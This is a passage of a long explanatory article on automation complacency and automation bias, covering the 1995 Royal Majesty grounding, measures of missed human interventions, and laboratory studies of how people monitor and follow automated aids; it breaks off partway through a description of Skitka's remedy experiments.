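# Automation complacency and automation bias: why people fail to intervene when automation is wrong

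## What a missed intervention is

Automation complacency and automation bias are two ways people fail to correct an automated system that has gone wrong. Complacency means not monitoring the system closely enough to notice its failure in time. Automation bias is an error of judgement in which a person relies on the system's output instead of searching for information themselves. Research on both developed largely in aviation, where autopilots and warning systems took over much of the work of flying, and later spread to medicine and other fields.

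Many institutions now rely on people to catch machines' errors. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that many fields regard such oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard, but that it fails easily. To know how often it fails, we need to know how often people should have intervened but did not, and records of human interventions usually lack that number.

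### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

At about 22:25 on 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people aboard, ran onto a shoal 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles west of its intended track. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

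At 12:52 on 9 June, less than an hour after departure, the antenna cable of the ship's GPS receiver came loose at its connector. The satellite signal cut out, returned briefly, and disappeared for good at about 13:12. The receiver then switched, as designed, to dead reckoning, which estimated the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, with no correction for wind or current. The autopilot was not programmed to recognise the change and went on steering by these estimates as if they were satellite fixes. Wind and sea pushed the ship sideways at an average of about half a knot, while the map display on the bridge kept showing it on its planned line.

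The warnings were weak. The receiver, in the chart room behind the main console, chirped for one second and then displayed SOL and DR in small characters. The installer had never connected the external alarm. The autopilot had its own position alarm, which sounded if the receiver's position differed from the autopilot's separate estimate by more than 200 metres. But once the receiver was on dead reckoning, both estimates used the same compass and speed log, so they matched all the way to the shoal and the alarm did not sound.

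The crew still had ways to discover the error. A second receiver, which used the land-based radio navigation system Loran-C, gave the correct position at the site of the grounding. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, but they took the coordinates from the GPS, so the plot repeated the error. The depth alarm was set to 0 metres, its harbour setting, instead of the usual 3. At 3 metres, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

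On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes, and assumed it was that buoy without checking by eye. The target was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the right one. The second officer, who relieved him at 20:00, never saw the next buoy in the lanes but told the master he had, because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

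Based on the times in the ship's automatic log, the error lasted about 33 and a half hours, though the NTSB elsewhere says it lasted more than 34. In the NTSB's account of the voyage, the crew took over from the autopilot only once. At 22:20, five minutes before the grounding, the ship veered without warning and the second officer switched to manual steering.

### Two roles, and the condition that the person could have known

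The officers were doing two jobs at once. They supervised an automated process, an autopilot that would keep steering unless somebody stopped it. They also made their own decisions with a decision aid, a system that alerts or advises a person who keeps the final say. The map display was the chief officer's decision aid when he had to identify the radar target.

A person in either role may need to intervene. An *automation error* occurs when an automated system acts wrongly, gives wrong advice, or fails to warn when it should. An intervention is *needed* when the automation errs and a person could correct the error with the information and authority available. A needed intervention is *missed* when nobody makes it or it comes too late to help.

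The second half of the definition of a needed intervention excludes errors that could be recognised only in hindsight. Gaube and colleagues similarly say that an overseer can intervene only if they have the understanding to recognise that action is necessary and the control to carry it out. "Available" here means within reach, whether or not the person looked. The letters DR were on the receiver's screen from the start, and the officers testified that they knew what the letters meant. A Loran-C reading would have revealed little in the first hour or two, because near Bermuda the two systems could normally differ by up to a mile and the ship had not yet drifted that far. By the second day, a reading would have shown clearly that the ship was off course.

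Evidence can be physically present without counting toward a missed intervention. At 20:42 a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, giving a position about 17 miles from where the second officer believed he was. The call was in English but without urgency, amid a conversation in Portuguese, and the NTSB thought it reasonable that he did not respond. But it held that he should have checked his position at once in response to the red lights and the missing buoy. An operator can miss a needed intervention without being solely to blame. The NTSB's probable causes included the officers' reliance on the bridge system, the system's design and the company's training.

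The number of interventions the crew missed depends on what counts as one. The loose cable was a single failure, but it lasted through nine four-hour watches and more than thirty hourly plots, and each plot was a chance to check the receiver's status. The count could be one, nine or more than thirty, so anyone who computes a rate has to choose the unit first.

### Four outcomes and two rates

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection, the theory of how well an observer tells a signal from its background. Applied to interventions, it gives four outcomes:

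| | Person intervened | Person did not intervene |
|---|---|---|
| **Intervention needed** | *a*: needed and made | *b*: needed and not made |
| **Intervention not needed** | *c*: not needed but made | *d*: neither |

The letters stand for numbers of cases. Cell *d* holds mostly cases in which the automation was right, along with errors that nobody could have corrected. Leaving late interventions aside for a moment, two rates follow:

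- **Catch rate** = *a* / (*a* + *b*), the share of needed interventions that people made.
- **Override rate** = (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*), the share of all automated actions or recommendations that people overrode, rightly or wrongly.

Suppose that a system handles 1,000 cases, 50 of which need an intervention. People make 20 of those, miss 30, and override the system needlessly 10 times. The catch rate is 40% and the override rate is 3%. Now suppose that another system needs only 20 interventions in 1,000 cases, and that people make all 20 and again add 10 needless ones. The catch rate is 100%, and the override rate is still 3%. In general, if *p* is the share of cases that need an intervention, *C* the catch rate, and *f* the share of the remaining cases in which people intervene anyway, then

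override rate = *pC* + (1 − *p*)*f*.

The override rate alone cannot fix *C*, because *p* and *f* are unknown as well.

An *intervention record* is any log of the times people overrode, corrected or took over from automation. Both of the imaginary systems would produce a record with 30 entries, since only *a* and *c* involve an act that a log can capture. The first system's 30 misses leave no entry, and neither do its 940 uneventful cases. Some logs have an entry for every case because the person must click to accept, but wrongly and rightly accepted items get the same entry. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) points out that in safety-critical engineering, a recorded human acceptance does not by itself establish that the accepted item is correct.

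Late interventions complicate the count. The second officer's switch to manual steering was an override, so it would appear in a record of takeovers, but it should count as a miss in the catch rate. Someone who had only that record would see one intervention in a day and a half and might take it for a success. The evidence of the long failure was in the ship's automatic log, which had recorded courses alternating between 197° and 000° while the ship was heading about 336°. Investigators later reconstructed the failure from this log.

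### Complacency, bias and the errors that follow

*Automation complacency* means monitoring automation less than some standard requires, so that its failures are missed or noticed late. On the Royal Majesty, one standard was a company circular that required a position check at least every 30 minutes without specifying how. The NTSB cited another, the traditional practice of using two independent sources. Without a standard, a missed failure does not show that anyone monitored too little, which is one reason some researchers doubt that complacency is a real phenomenon.

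*Automation bias* means using a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes a definition by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, who describe it as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb, here something like "if the system raises no alarm, nothing is wrong".

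An *omission error* is a failure to act on a problem because the automation did not point it out. The officers made this error when they waited for a position alarm that could not sound. A *commission error* is following an automated instruction or recommendation that is wrong, despite available evidence against it. The second officer came close to a pure example when he held to the map's track after the lookouts had reported lights that did not belong there. Current usage still includes both errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes users who overlook problems that a system fails to flag and users who act on its incorrect advice.

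Complacency and omission errors overlap. An officer who does not look at the receiver because no alarm has sounded is monitoring too little, and is also taking the silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. Both descriptions fit the same missed intervention, so telling them apart requires knowing what the person looked at and why, which accident reports can seldom establish.

### Three conditions that resemble them

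Attention declines over a long, uneventful watch, even for a lookout scanning an empty sea with no automation. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. Complacency, by contrast, depends on what the person expects of the automation, so experiments on monitoring vary the system's reliability and hold the length of the watch constant. The vigilance decrement does not explain the Royal Majesty case well. The second officer disregarded the first light about half an hour into his watch, after some seven hours of sleep and a two-hour nap, and the investigators ruled out fatigue.

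Loss of skill is slower. People who leave a task to a machine for months or years may become worse at doing it, and so at judging whether the machine does it well. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists de-skilling separately from over-reliance and reduced awareness of the situation. In medicine, *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) warns that the human in the loop may gradually become less able to check the system's errors.

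In the definition of a needed intervention, "could have corrected it" should refer to what a competent person in the same job could do. If it referred to the particular person's current ability, fewer interventions would count as needed as skills decayed, and the catch rate could rise while safety got worse. The Royal Majesty's officers do not seem to have lost the basic skill, since the master found Nantucket on the radar within minutes of the first lurch.

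The opposite fault is to reject good automated advice. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) discusses this as algorithm aversion, in which people distrust an algorithm even after seeing evidence that it outperforms them, and so ignore correct predictions. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used *misuse* for relying on automation too much and *disuse* for relying on it too little. Disuse falls in cell *c* of the table, so unlike a missed intervention it leaves entries in the record of overrides, which can make the staff look alert.

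The letters SOL and DR had appeared on the Royal Majesty during earlier, brief signal disturbances, and the NTSB suggested that the officers had perhaps learned to pay them little attention. If so, they showed both faults on the same voyage, discounting a correct warning and trusting a false map.

### Two hard cases

An operator may notice the error too late to act. When the master reached the bridge, he switched on the second radar, saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away, checked the chart and ordered hard right rudder. The ship struck before the helmsman could respond. No one could have corrected the error in that last moment, so it does not count as a needed intervention. The episode still counts as missed because an earlier correction would have worked, and the evidence for it had been on the bridge for hours.

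If automation fails without any earlier sign and leaves less time than a competent person needs to react, that is an automation error but not a missed intervention. Excluding these errors may make a system's catch rate look good even when it often fails too fast for anyone to respond, because those failures don't count as misses. Gaube and colleagues warn of arrangements that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so. A catch rate should therefore come with a count of the errors that nobody had a chance to correct.

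A person can miss an intervention even if they would have made the same mistake without the automation. Suppose a doctor overlooks a dangerous drug interaction, the prescribing software gives no warning, and the doctor would have overlooked it on paper too. This is a missed intervention because the software should have warned the doctor, who had the information needed to catch the problem. It doesn't establish automation bias, which implies that the aid changed what the person did. Showing that requires an *unaided baseline*, which is how well comparable people do on the same cases without the automation.

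In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to give alerts than in a control condition without the software. We can attribute only that excess to the software. Errors that people would miss with or without the software still count as missed interventions if it should have warned of them.

A stricter measure counts only cases in which a person's initially correct judgement gives way to erroneous advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, attributes this measure to a 2012 proposal by Goddard and colleagues. It excludes mistakes the person had already made alone. But it requires a judgement before the advice arrives, so it also excludes people who never formed one because the aid was there. It can't count omission errors either, because in those cases there is no advice to follow.

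For the Royal Majesty there is no baseline of either kind. The second officer said he reported the unseen buoy partly because the GPS showed the ship on track, which suggests the automation influenced him. But an officer willing to report a buoy he had not seen might also have been careless with a paper chart and a sextant, and one voyage isn't enough to rule that out.

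## Automation complacency: not watching automation that usually works

In a laboratory, researchers can have people do the same task with and without automation, a comparison that the Royal Majesty's voyage does not provide. In the 1980s, they began using such comparisons to test whether people watch a process less closely once a machine handles it.

### From incident reports to experiments

The term spread through aviation incident reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots and controllers report incidents, uses complacency as a coding category. It defines complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an ..." (quoted in *Nothing Can Go Wrong*, Gawron's 2019 review of complacency research). Coders have to infer this state of mind from the fact that somebody missed something. In 1981 the human-factors researcher Earl Wiener asked, in the title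 of a conference paper, whether the term was useful for air safety.

Jones and Endsley (1996), as summarised by Gawron, examined errors of awareness in reports of 143 incidents from January 1986 to May 1992. Failure to monitor was the most common error, and the most frequent reason for it was distraction by another task. They listed over-reliance on automation as a separate reason.

### Two experiments with little effect

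Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, made two early attempts to measure complacency. In the first, *Performance of Air Traffic Control Specialists (ATCS's) on a Laboratory Radar Monitoring Task* (1982), 16 experienced controllers watched a simulated radar screen for two hours and had to press a button when an aircraft's altitude went outside set limits. Half of them then corrected the altitude themselves. The other half needed to step in only if the computer had not corrected it within a minute. The controllers with the computer were somewhat slower to notice the deviations, but with eight people in each group the difference was not statistically significant. The computer always corrected the altitude in time, so the experiment could not test whether controllers would miss a failure.

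The later experiment included real failures. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), in *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, asked 40 students to find pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on the same flight path. Half had an aid that announced such pairs. The experimenters warned this group that the aid would miss a few pairs and that backing it up was an important part of their job. The aid missed two, one about midway through the first half hour and one near the end of the two-hour session.

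The aided students caught 35 of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (87.5%), and the unaided students caught 36 of the same 40 (90%). The aid slowed students down at first. Aided students took an average of 28.2 seconds to find the first missed pair, compared with 14.1 seconds for unaided students. For the second missed pair, the averages were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, and the difference was no longer significant.

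Thackray and Touchstone thought the students, who took the simulation seriously and saw themselves as the computer's backup, might have been motivated enough to stay alert. The design also made complacency hard to produce. The students had no other task, and each pair of aircraft stayed on the screen for up to 90 seconds. They also had to watch for altitude digits changing to three Xs, which the aid did not announce, so they kept scanning the digits that would reveal a missed pair. The first failure came after only a few successful alerts, when they had little reason yet to rely on the aid. With only 40 opportunities per group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points.

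### Three tasks at once

The effect appeared when people had more to do. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had 40 people work on a simple flight simulation across two experiments. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), a technical report by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, gives the procedure for the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

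Each participant did three tasks on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, and they pumped fuel between tanks to hold the two main tanks at a set level. They also watched four gauges for temperature and pressure, though software did most of that work. When a pointer moved out of its normal range, the software usually turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the software failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the fault corrected itself.

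Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. For half of the participants, reliability was constant: the software caught either 14 of the 16 faults in every block (87.5%), leaving two for the person, or 9 of the 16 (56.25%), leaving seven. For the others, reliability alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told everyone to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the software was not fully reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. Participants completed four half-hour sessions, and the software shut down for the last 20 minutes.

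The prediction drew on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment, a fixed view that people form when they first encounter something and hold more firmly each time it behaves the same way. Automation should encourage such a view if its reliability is constant, even if poor, but not if its reliability keeps changing.

On average, people whose software had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, and people whose software varied in reliability caught 82%. The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but by about 20 minutes the gap was substantial, and it remained. When the software shut down, the constant-reliability group improved but did not catch up. In the other experiment, where watching the gauges was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures whether reliability varied or not, so the pointers were easy enough to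 see for someone who was looking at them.

The design ruled out other explanations. Both groups had detected faults well when they practised without automation, so the constant-reliability group was no less able. Frequent failures alone also do not explain why the variable group stayed alert. People with constantly poor software had seven failures in every block, more than the variable group's average of four and a half, but did no better than people with constantly good software.

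The constant-reliability group did no better than the other group at tracking or fuel management. They may have neglected the gauges to improve at those tasks, but they seem to have gained little by it. This is some evidence against the argument that neglecting reliable automation can be a sensible use of attention, although the groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest gain.

The two constant levels also show that a count of interventions can be misleading. If two people each caught about one in three failures, the one with the better software would intervene less than once every ten minutes, and the one with the poorer software more than twice in the same time. Judged by interventions alone, the second person would look over three times as active, though both missed the same share of failures.

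In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, one of the three tasks ran automatically while participants did the other two, and the automation occasionally deviated from what it should do. When asked afterwards what they had noticed, participants reported 50% of the deviations when tracking was automated, 40% for gauge monitoring and 25% for fuel management. These figures depend on memory, and the experimenters did not ask after every block so that participants would not start looking for deviations.

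### One failure in a session

Automation in normal working life fails far less often than every few minutes. In 1996 Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman reported an experiment in which the automation failed only once per session. Only about half of the participants who were also doing other tasks caught the failure, and fewer caught it when it came late in the session than when it came early. The late drop may have occurred because people had seen the automation work for longer, but they had also been on watch for longer, and the vigilance decrement alone would make them worse.

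Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied monitoring of automation whose reliability was closer to that of real equipment. Participants flew a simulated aircraft by hand while watching several displays for failures. Their monitoring was severely impaired when the automation was realistically reliable, and it also declined as they gained experience with the system. They were worse at detecting failures on displays that took more thought to interpret. Tests that use a gauge whose pointer visibly leaves its range may therefore overestimate how well people monitor equipment whose faults they have to work out from several readings.

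### Looking without noticing

In the early experiments, the automated gauges sat at the edge of the screen, away from the manual tasks, so people may have missed the failures only because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, moved the gauges to the centre. The six people working with a constant reliability of 87.5% still monitored poorly, unlike the six working with variable reliability. The study had only twelve participants, but its results matched the earlier pattern.

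In another experiment that year, Duley and colleagues laid the automated display over the tracking task, so that anyone steering the target had the gauges in view, but the effect persisted. Looking at a display evidently doesn't guarantee that a person takes in what it shows, which limits what designers can achieve by rearranging a screen.

Practice did not help much either. People in the constant-reliability group used the software for more than an hour and a half before it shut down, and their detection stayed low throughout. In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency. However, the practice researchers have tested is short compared with experience on the job. Singh, Tiwari and Singh, for instance, compared 30 and 60 minutes of training in an experiment on 120 non-pilots.

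Handing the task back to the person for a while seems to work better. In adaptive task allocation, a task passes between the machine and the person during a session, either according to a plan based on expected demands or in response to how well the person is doing. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* that both methods improved people's monitoring of the automation.

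When people stop watching the display, their attention may go to other tasks if they have several to do, but their minds can also wander without a competing task. Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) found this in *A Preliminary Study on the Influence of Automation over Mind Wandering Frequency*. Six volunteers steered a drone around obstacles in one 45-minute session and watched software do it in another. About every two minutes, they answered a questionnaire about what they had been thinking. In the first half of each session, mind wandering was equally common with and without automation. In the second half, the median share of reports that described mind wandering was 80% with automation and 40% without.

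A result from six people is weak evidence, but it is a reason to doubt that removing all other duties would solve the problem. People in the single-task experiment detected nearly every failure, but they had one to find every few minutes.

### Controllers, pilots and drivers

Most of these participants were students or other non-specialists, and professionals might well do better. During ordinary monitoring in the 1982 experiment, the controllers noticed altitude deviations faster than a comparison group of students and missed fewer, although they slowed down just as much in the last half hour. Thackray and Touchstone suggested that training and experience might let controllers sustain attention even with little to do.

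Later work with controllers was less reassuring. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave fully qualified controllers an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. When the aid worked reliably, the controllers performed better and had less mental work. When it was imperfect, it made them worse at detecting a particular conflict than they were without it. Eye tracking showed that controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar less often than when they worked without the aid.

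This evidence fits a failure to look, while with the superimposed gauges, people missed things even though they were looking in the right place. Both can happen, and a gaze record alone can rule out only the first. Newer research tries to identify lapses from gaze. Li, Li and Lyu (2025), in *Tracking the Unseen and Unaware*, study eye-tracking measures of controllers' failures to detect warnings in digital towers, where controllers must pick out warnings from increasingly complex visual displays. A missed warning is easier to identify afterwards than an automation error that produced no warning.

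Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people, including pilots, could choose whether to let automation do a task. When the automation failed, a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the failure. These pilots may have been watching and still decided to rely on it, so the result is clearer evidence of misplaced reliance than of poor monitoring. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that complacency affects both novices and experts. Parasuraman was an author of many of the studies they reviewed, so work from other groups, such as Bailey and Scerbo's, is more valuable than its volume suggests.

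Drivers can also fail to intervene when automation fails. In *Driver behavior in an emergency situation in the automated highway system* (1999), de Waard, van der Hulst and colleagues put 20 people in a driving simulator with automated control, in some conditions as part of a closely spaced line of cars. In an emergency test, the automation failed and drivers had to take over speed control to avoid coming within 0.1 metres of the car ahead, but only half of them did.

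The researchers described this as complacency, but some of the drivers probably saw the danger and either waited for the system to deal with it or did not know that it was no longer working. A car 10 centimetres away is hard to overlook, and participants later rated the emergency as the riskiest condition. More monitoring would not have helped any drivers who failed to intervene while watching the road. The researchers recommended that the automation show its status clearly and make its failures conspicuous.

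### What reliability, workload and trust contribute

Experiments have given different results on how much the level of reliability matters. In the 1992 report, people did equally badly with software that caught 56% of faults and with software that caught 87.5%, as long as the figure stayed constant, but only about six people were tested at each level. May and colleagues (1993) found that people caught more failures when reliability was lower, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand. Bailey and Scerbo likewise found that monitoring got worse as reliability rose. Most plausibly, both level and steadiness matter, and the 1992 experiment was too small, or its range of reliability too low, to show the effect of level.

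People monitor automation less well when they have other tasks to do at the same time. With the same gauges and software, monitoring was nearly perfect when it was the only task, but poor when people had to steer and pump fuel as well. Distraction was also the leading reason for failures to monitor in the incident reports. An operator who uses the time freed by automation to take on extra work may therefore recreate the conditions in which people monitored poorly.

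Trust may explain why people monitor reliable automation poorly, since people who trust a machine should check it less. In *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, Bailey (2004) found that participants who reported more trust and confidence in automation monitored worse. But greater reliability both raised trust and lowered monitoring performance, so high trust and poor monitoring would tend to occur together even if trust itself had no effect. Isolating the effect of trust requires comparing people who used equally reliable systems.

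Questionnaires have added little evidence linking complacent attitudes to poor monitoring. The complacency-potential scale, by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, uses 20 statements to measure attitudes to everyday automation, such as whether cash machines save time. Gawron reports that Prinzel and colleagues (2001) gave it to 40 students and split them at the median score. The half with more complacent attitudes was worse at monitoring automation, but also at tracking by hand. Scores on the scale correlated at about 0.6 with proneness to boredom and 0.7 with everyday lapses of attention. The scale may partly measure general inattention.

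People's reports about their own attention are also a poor guide to how well they monitor automation. In the 1989 radar experiment, students with and without the aid gave similar ratings for attentiveness and effort, even though the aided group took twice as long to find the first missed pair. A manager who asks staff whether they trust a system or feel alert while using it will learn little about how many of its errors they catch.

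### Are first failures the hardest to catch?

The *first-failure effect* is the tendency for people to miss the first failure of a previously reliable system more often than later ones. The proposed explanation is that people watch a system more closely after they have seen it fail. If that is right, a new system's early failure record is especially incomplete, and a known failure should make people more careful for a time.

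Some results are consistent with complacency falling after people see the automation fail. The students with the radar aid were slow to find the first pair it missed, but took close to the normal time to find the second. In the drone study, mind wandering fell slightly after the session's only automation error. Gouraud and colleagues took this as a sign of reduced complacency, though the result came from six people.

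But the radar experiment points in the opposite direction if we count misses instead of seconds. All the misses in both groups came in the last half hour, so the aided students caught all 20 of the first failures but only 15 of the 20 second ones. Tiredness probably explains most of that drop, since the unaided students also went from 20 to 16. Gawron notes that Riley's student participants used the automation no less after it had failed. In the gauge experiment, people whose automation had constant reliability had at least two failures in every block and still caught only a third of them. If a single failure were enough to restore attention, that group should have recovered within the first half hour.

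Participants may not have known about most of those failures. Uncaught faults corrected themselves after ten seconds, and only correct responses produced feedback. A participant who missed a failure therefore had no way to learn from it and could reasonably believe the software was working well. This suggests that the effect depends on whether people find out about the first failure, which would help explain the mixed evidence. In workplaces where errors have no immediate visible consequences, many failures may have occurred without operators knowing.

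### Why real detection may be worse

Researchers need failures to measure detection, so they make automation fail far more often than any employer would accept.

| Experiment | Other tasks | Automation failures | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thackray and Touchstone, 1989 | None | Two in two hours | 87.5% of failures |
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant reliability | Tracking and fuel | Two or seven per ten minutes | 33% of failures |
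| Parasuraman and colleagues, variable reliability | Tracking and fuel | Two and seven per ten minutes, alternating | 82% of failures |
| Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996 | Other tasks | One per session | About half of participants |
| de Waard and colleagues | None reported | One emergency | Half of participants |

A participant with the better version of the constant software had 20 failures to catch in 100 minutes. If a real system failed once in 1,000 hours, an operator would need 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work, to see as many. The experimenters had also told participants that failures would occur. Rare events are harder to detect than frequent ones in most vigilance tasks, and a person who has never seen a system fail has no memory of a failure to prompt a check. Thackray and Touchstone warned against generalising from their good results to systems with extremely low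 failure rates, and thought that definite answers might require long field studies with deliberately introduced errors.

In the table, people caught a single failure about half the time and frequent failures under constant reliability only a third of the time. These figures are not comparable, because the tasks and the time people had to respond differed. Comparisons within one experiment are better evidence that rarer failures are harder to catch. Bailey and Scerbo, for example, found that monitoring fell as reliability rose.

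Other features of the laboratory probably make detection look worse than it is in real work. Participants had ten seconds to catch a gauge fault, while many real failures last for minutes or hours, as the one on the Royal Majesty did. They risked nothing by missing a fault and were told to concentrate on something else. Professionals may also have colleagues and independent alarms to back them up. So a catch rate of 33% is not even a pessimistic estimate for any cockpit or control room.

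When failures are realistically rare, each participant contributes only one hit or miss, so a precise estimate needs many participants. Half of 20 drivers took over in the simulator, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 27% to 73%.

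## Automation bias: errors of omission and commission

In the gauge experiments, the software's worst possible failure was to leave a fault uncorrected. A decision aid can also recommend the wrong action, and its user may take it. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier, working with NASA's Ames Research Center, and Linda Skitka, at the University of Illinois at Chicago, began studying omission and commission errors together because they theorized that both come from the same habit.

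### A shortcut and its proposed causes

Automation bias is the habit of waiting for the computer's prompt and following it without checking the instruments. This shortcut produces the right response nearly every time, but it leads to an omission error when the aid fails to flag a problem and to a commission error when the aid's recommendation is wrong.

In a 2000 interview with Aviation Today, Skitka gave several reasons for the habit, which fall into three groups. Checking takes effort, and most people avoid mental effort when they can. People may also think the computer has better judgement than they do and defer to it as they would to an authority. Or they may treat it as a member of the team and leave part of the responsibility to it. People generally try less hard in a group than alone, even when clapping and cheering, a tendency that psychologists call social loafing.

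Each cause suggests a different remedy. If people are saving effort, designers should make checking and correcting easier. If they are deferring to the computer, they need to learn how and when it goes wrong. If they are sharing responsibility, somebody should hold them accountable for the result. Skitka and Mosier tried versions of the last two remedies.

### An aid that was wrong 12 times in 100

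*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes the programme's central experiment, which Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to stay on a moving target, much as in Parasuraman's experiments. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, a gauge entered its red zone, or three gauges did so at once. The correct button depended on the event. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds if the student did not respond.

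Half of the students also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. It handled 88 of the 100 events correctly, failed to announce six, and on another six gave a directive that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters warned the aided students that the aid could fail in both ways and told them that the other instruments were always accurate, so the students could have used the gauges and the map to catch its errors. All of the aided students remembered afterwards that the other instruments were always accurate.

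| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Missed events, of the six the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong directives followed, of six | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided students missed 41% of the events the aid failed to announce, while the unaided students missed 3% of them. The tasks and instruments were otherwise identical, so the aid itself must have caused most of the misses. The aid's wrong directives caused even more errors. Only one aided student followed none of the six, and almost a quarter followed them all.

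The discussion in the NASA report incorrectly gives the aided students' accuracy on the six unannounced events as 65%. They missed a mean of 2.44 events, which implies 59% accuracy. The 65% appears to be the error rate for wrong directives, on which the students made a mean of 3.92 errors out of six. Aviation Today's account of the published article gives error rates that match these means, 41% for unannounced events and 65% for wrong directives.

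The students still did better with the aid than without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the events it handled properly and lost about six on the events it got wrong, for a net gain of five. Put per event, the aid added 0.127 correct responses when it was right and cost 0.515 when it was wrong. If people went on relying on it to the same degree, it would do more harm than good once it was wrong on about one event in five:

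0.127 × (1 − *p*) = 0.515 × *p*, so *p* ≈ 0.20.

People would probably rely less on an aid that failed so often, so the true threshold may be higher. The sum also treats all events as equally important, but in a cockpit a few missed engine failures could outweigh many prompt radio calls.

The unaided baseline is less reliable than it looks. Students without the aid responded correctly to only 82% of the 88 ordinary events, so their 97% on six critical events of the same kinds is surprisingly high. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because any button press counted as noticing a critical event, whereas an ordinary event required the right button. The remaining 3% is therefore the share of critical events to which unaided students did not respond at all, and they may have handled others wrongly. The totals also add up only if the unaided students received full marks on the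 six events for which the aided students had wrong directives. Both features raise the unaided group's score, so the aid's overall benefit may have been larger than five correct responses.

### What the students thought of the aid

The aided students relied on the aid too heavily even though they underestimated its reliability. On average, they estimated that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, and they underrated its directives by about as much. A general belief in the computer's superiority therefore can't fully explain their overreliance, although a person can know that an aid is sometimes wrong and still assume that it is right this time.

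The students' own ratings show little sign that the aid saved them effort. Both groups rated the task as equally difficult and reported trying equally hard. The aided students also tracked the target no better, so any attention the aid freed did not measurably improve their tracking. But people's ratings of their own effort were a poor guide to their monitoring in the radar experiment too, so this is weak evidence against the effort explanation.

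*Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on how people evaluate suggestions from AI, compared participants who only had to flag an error with participants who also had to type in the correct value. The extra step led people to make fewer corrections and accept more wrong suggestions. Some of them may have spotted an error and decided that correcting it was not worth the typing. In that case, their judgement was sound but the extra work kept them from intervening, and making corrections easier to enter would help more than urging them to be vigilant.

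Responsibility had a stronger link to errors in Skitka's data. Students who agreed that the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Those who believed the aid made them more accurate also made more of both (0.44 and 0.59). These results fit two of the proposed causes, but they come from 39 people who answered after the session. Someone who had just let the aid do the monitoring might well agree that it had taken over responsibility, whatever their original reason for relying on it.

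Skitka also found it puzzling that students who considered the aid more reliable made fewer errors. But if the correlations in the same report are labeled correctly, students who estimated that the aid failed more often made fewer errors. One would expect this, because a student who catches a wrong directive learns that the aid was wrong, while a student who follows it may never find out. Low trust could therefore be as much a result of catching errors as a cause.

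### A second person, a reminder and a warning

Skitka's group next tested three remedies on 144 students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, the pilot did the tracking and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped monitor the instruments while working through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. For half of the pairs and individuals, the word "Verify" appeared with every directive. The experimenters also gave three versions of the instructions: that participants could check the aid's directives, that they must check them, or that they must check them because people tend to make omission and commission errors with such aids.

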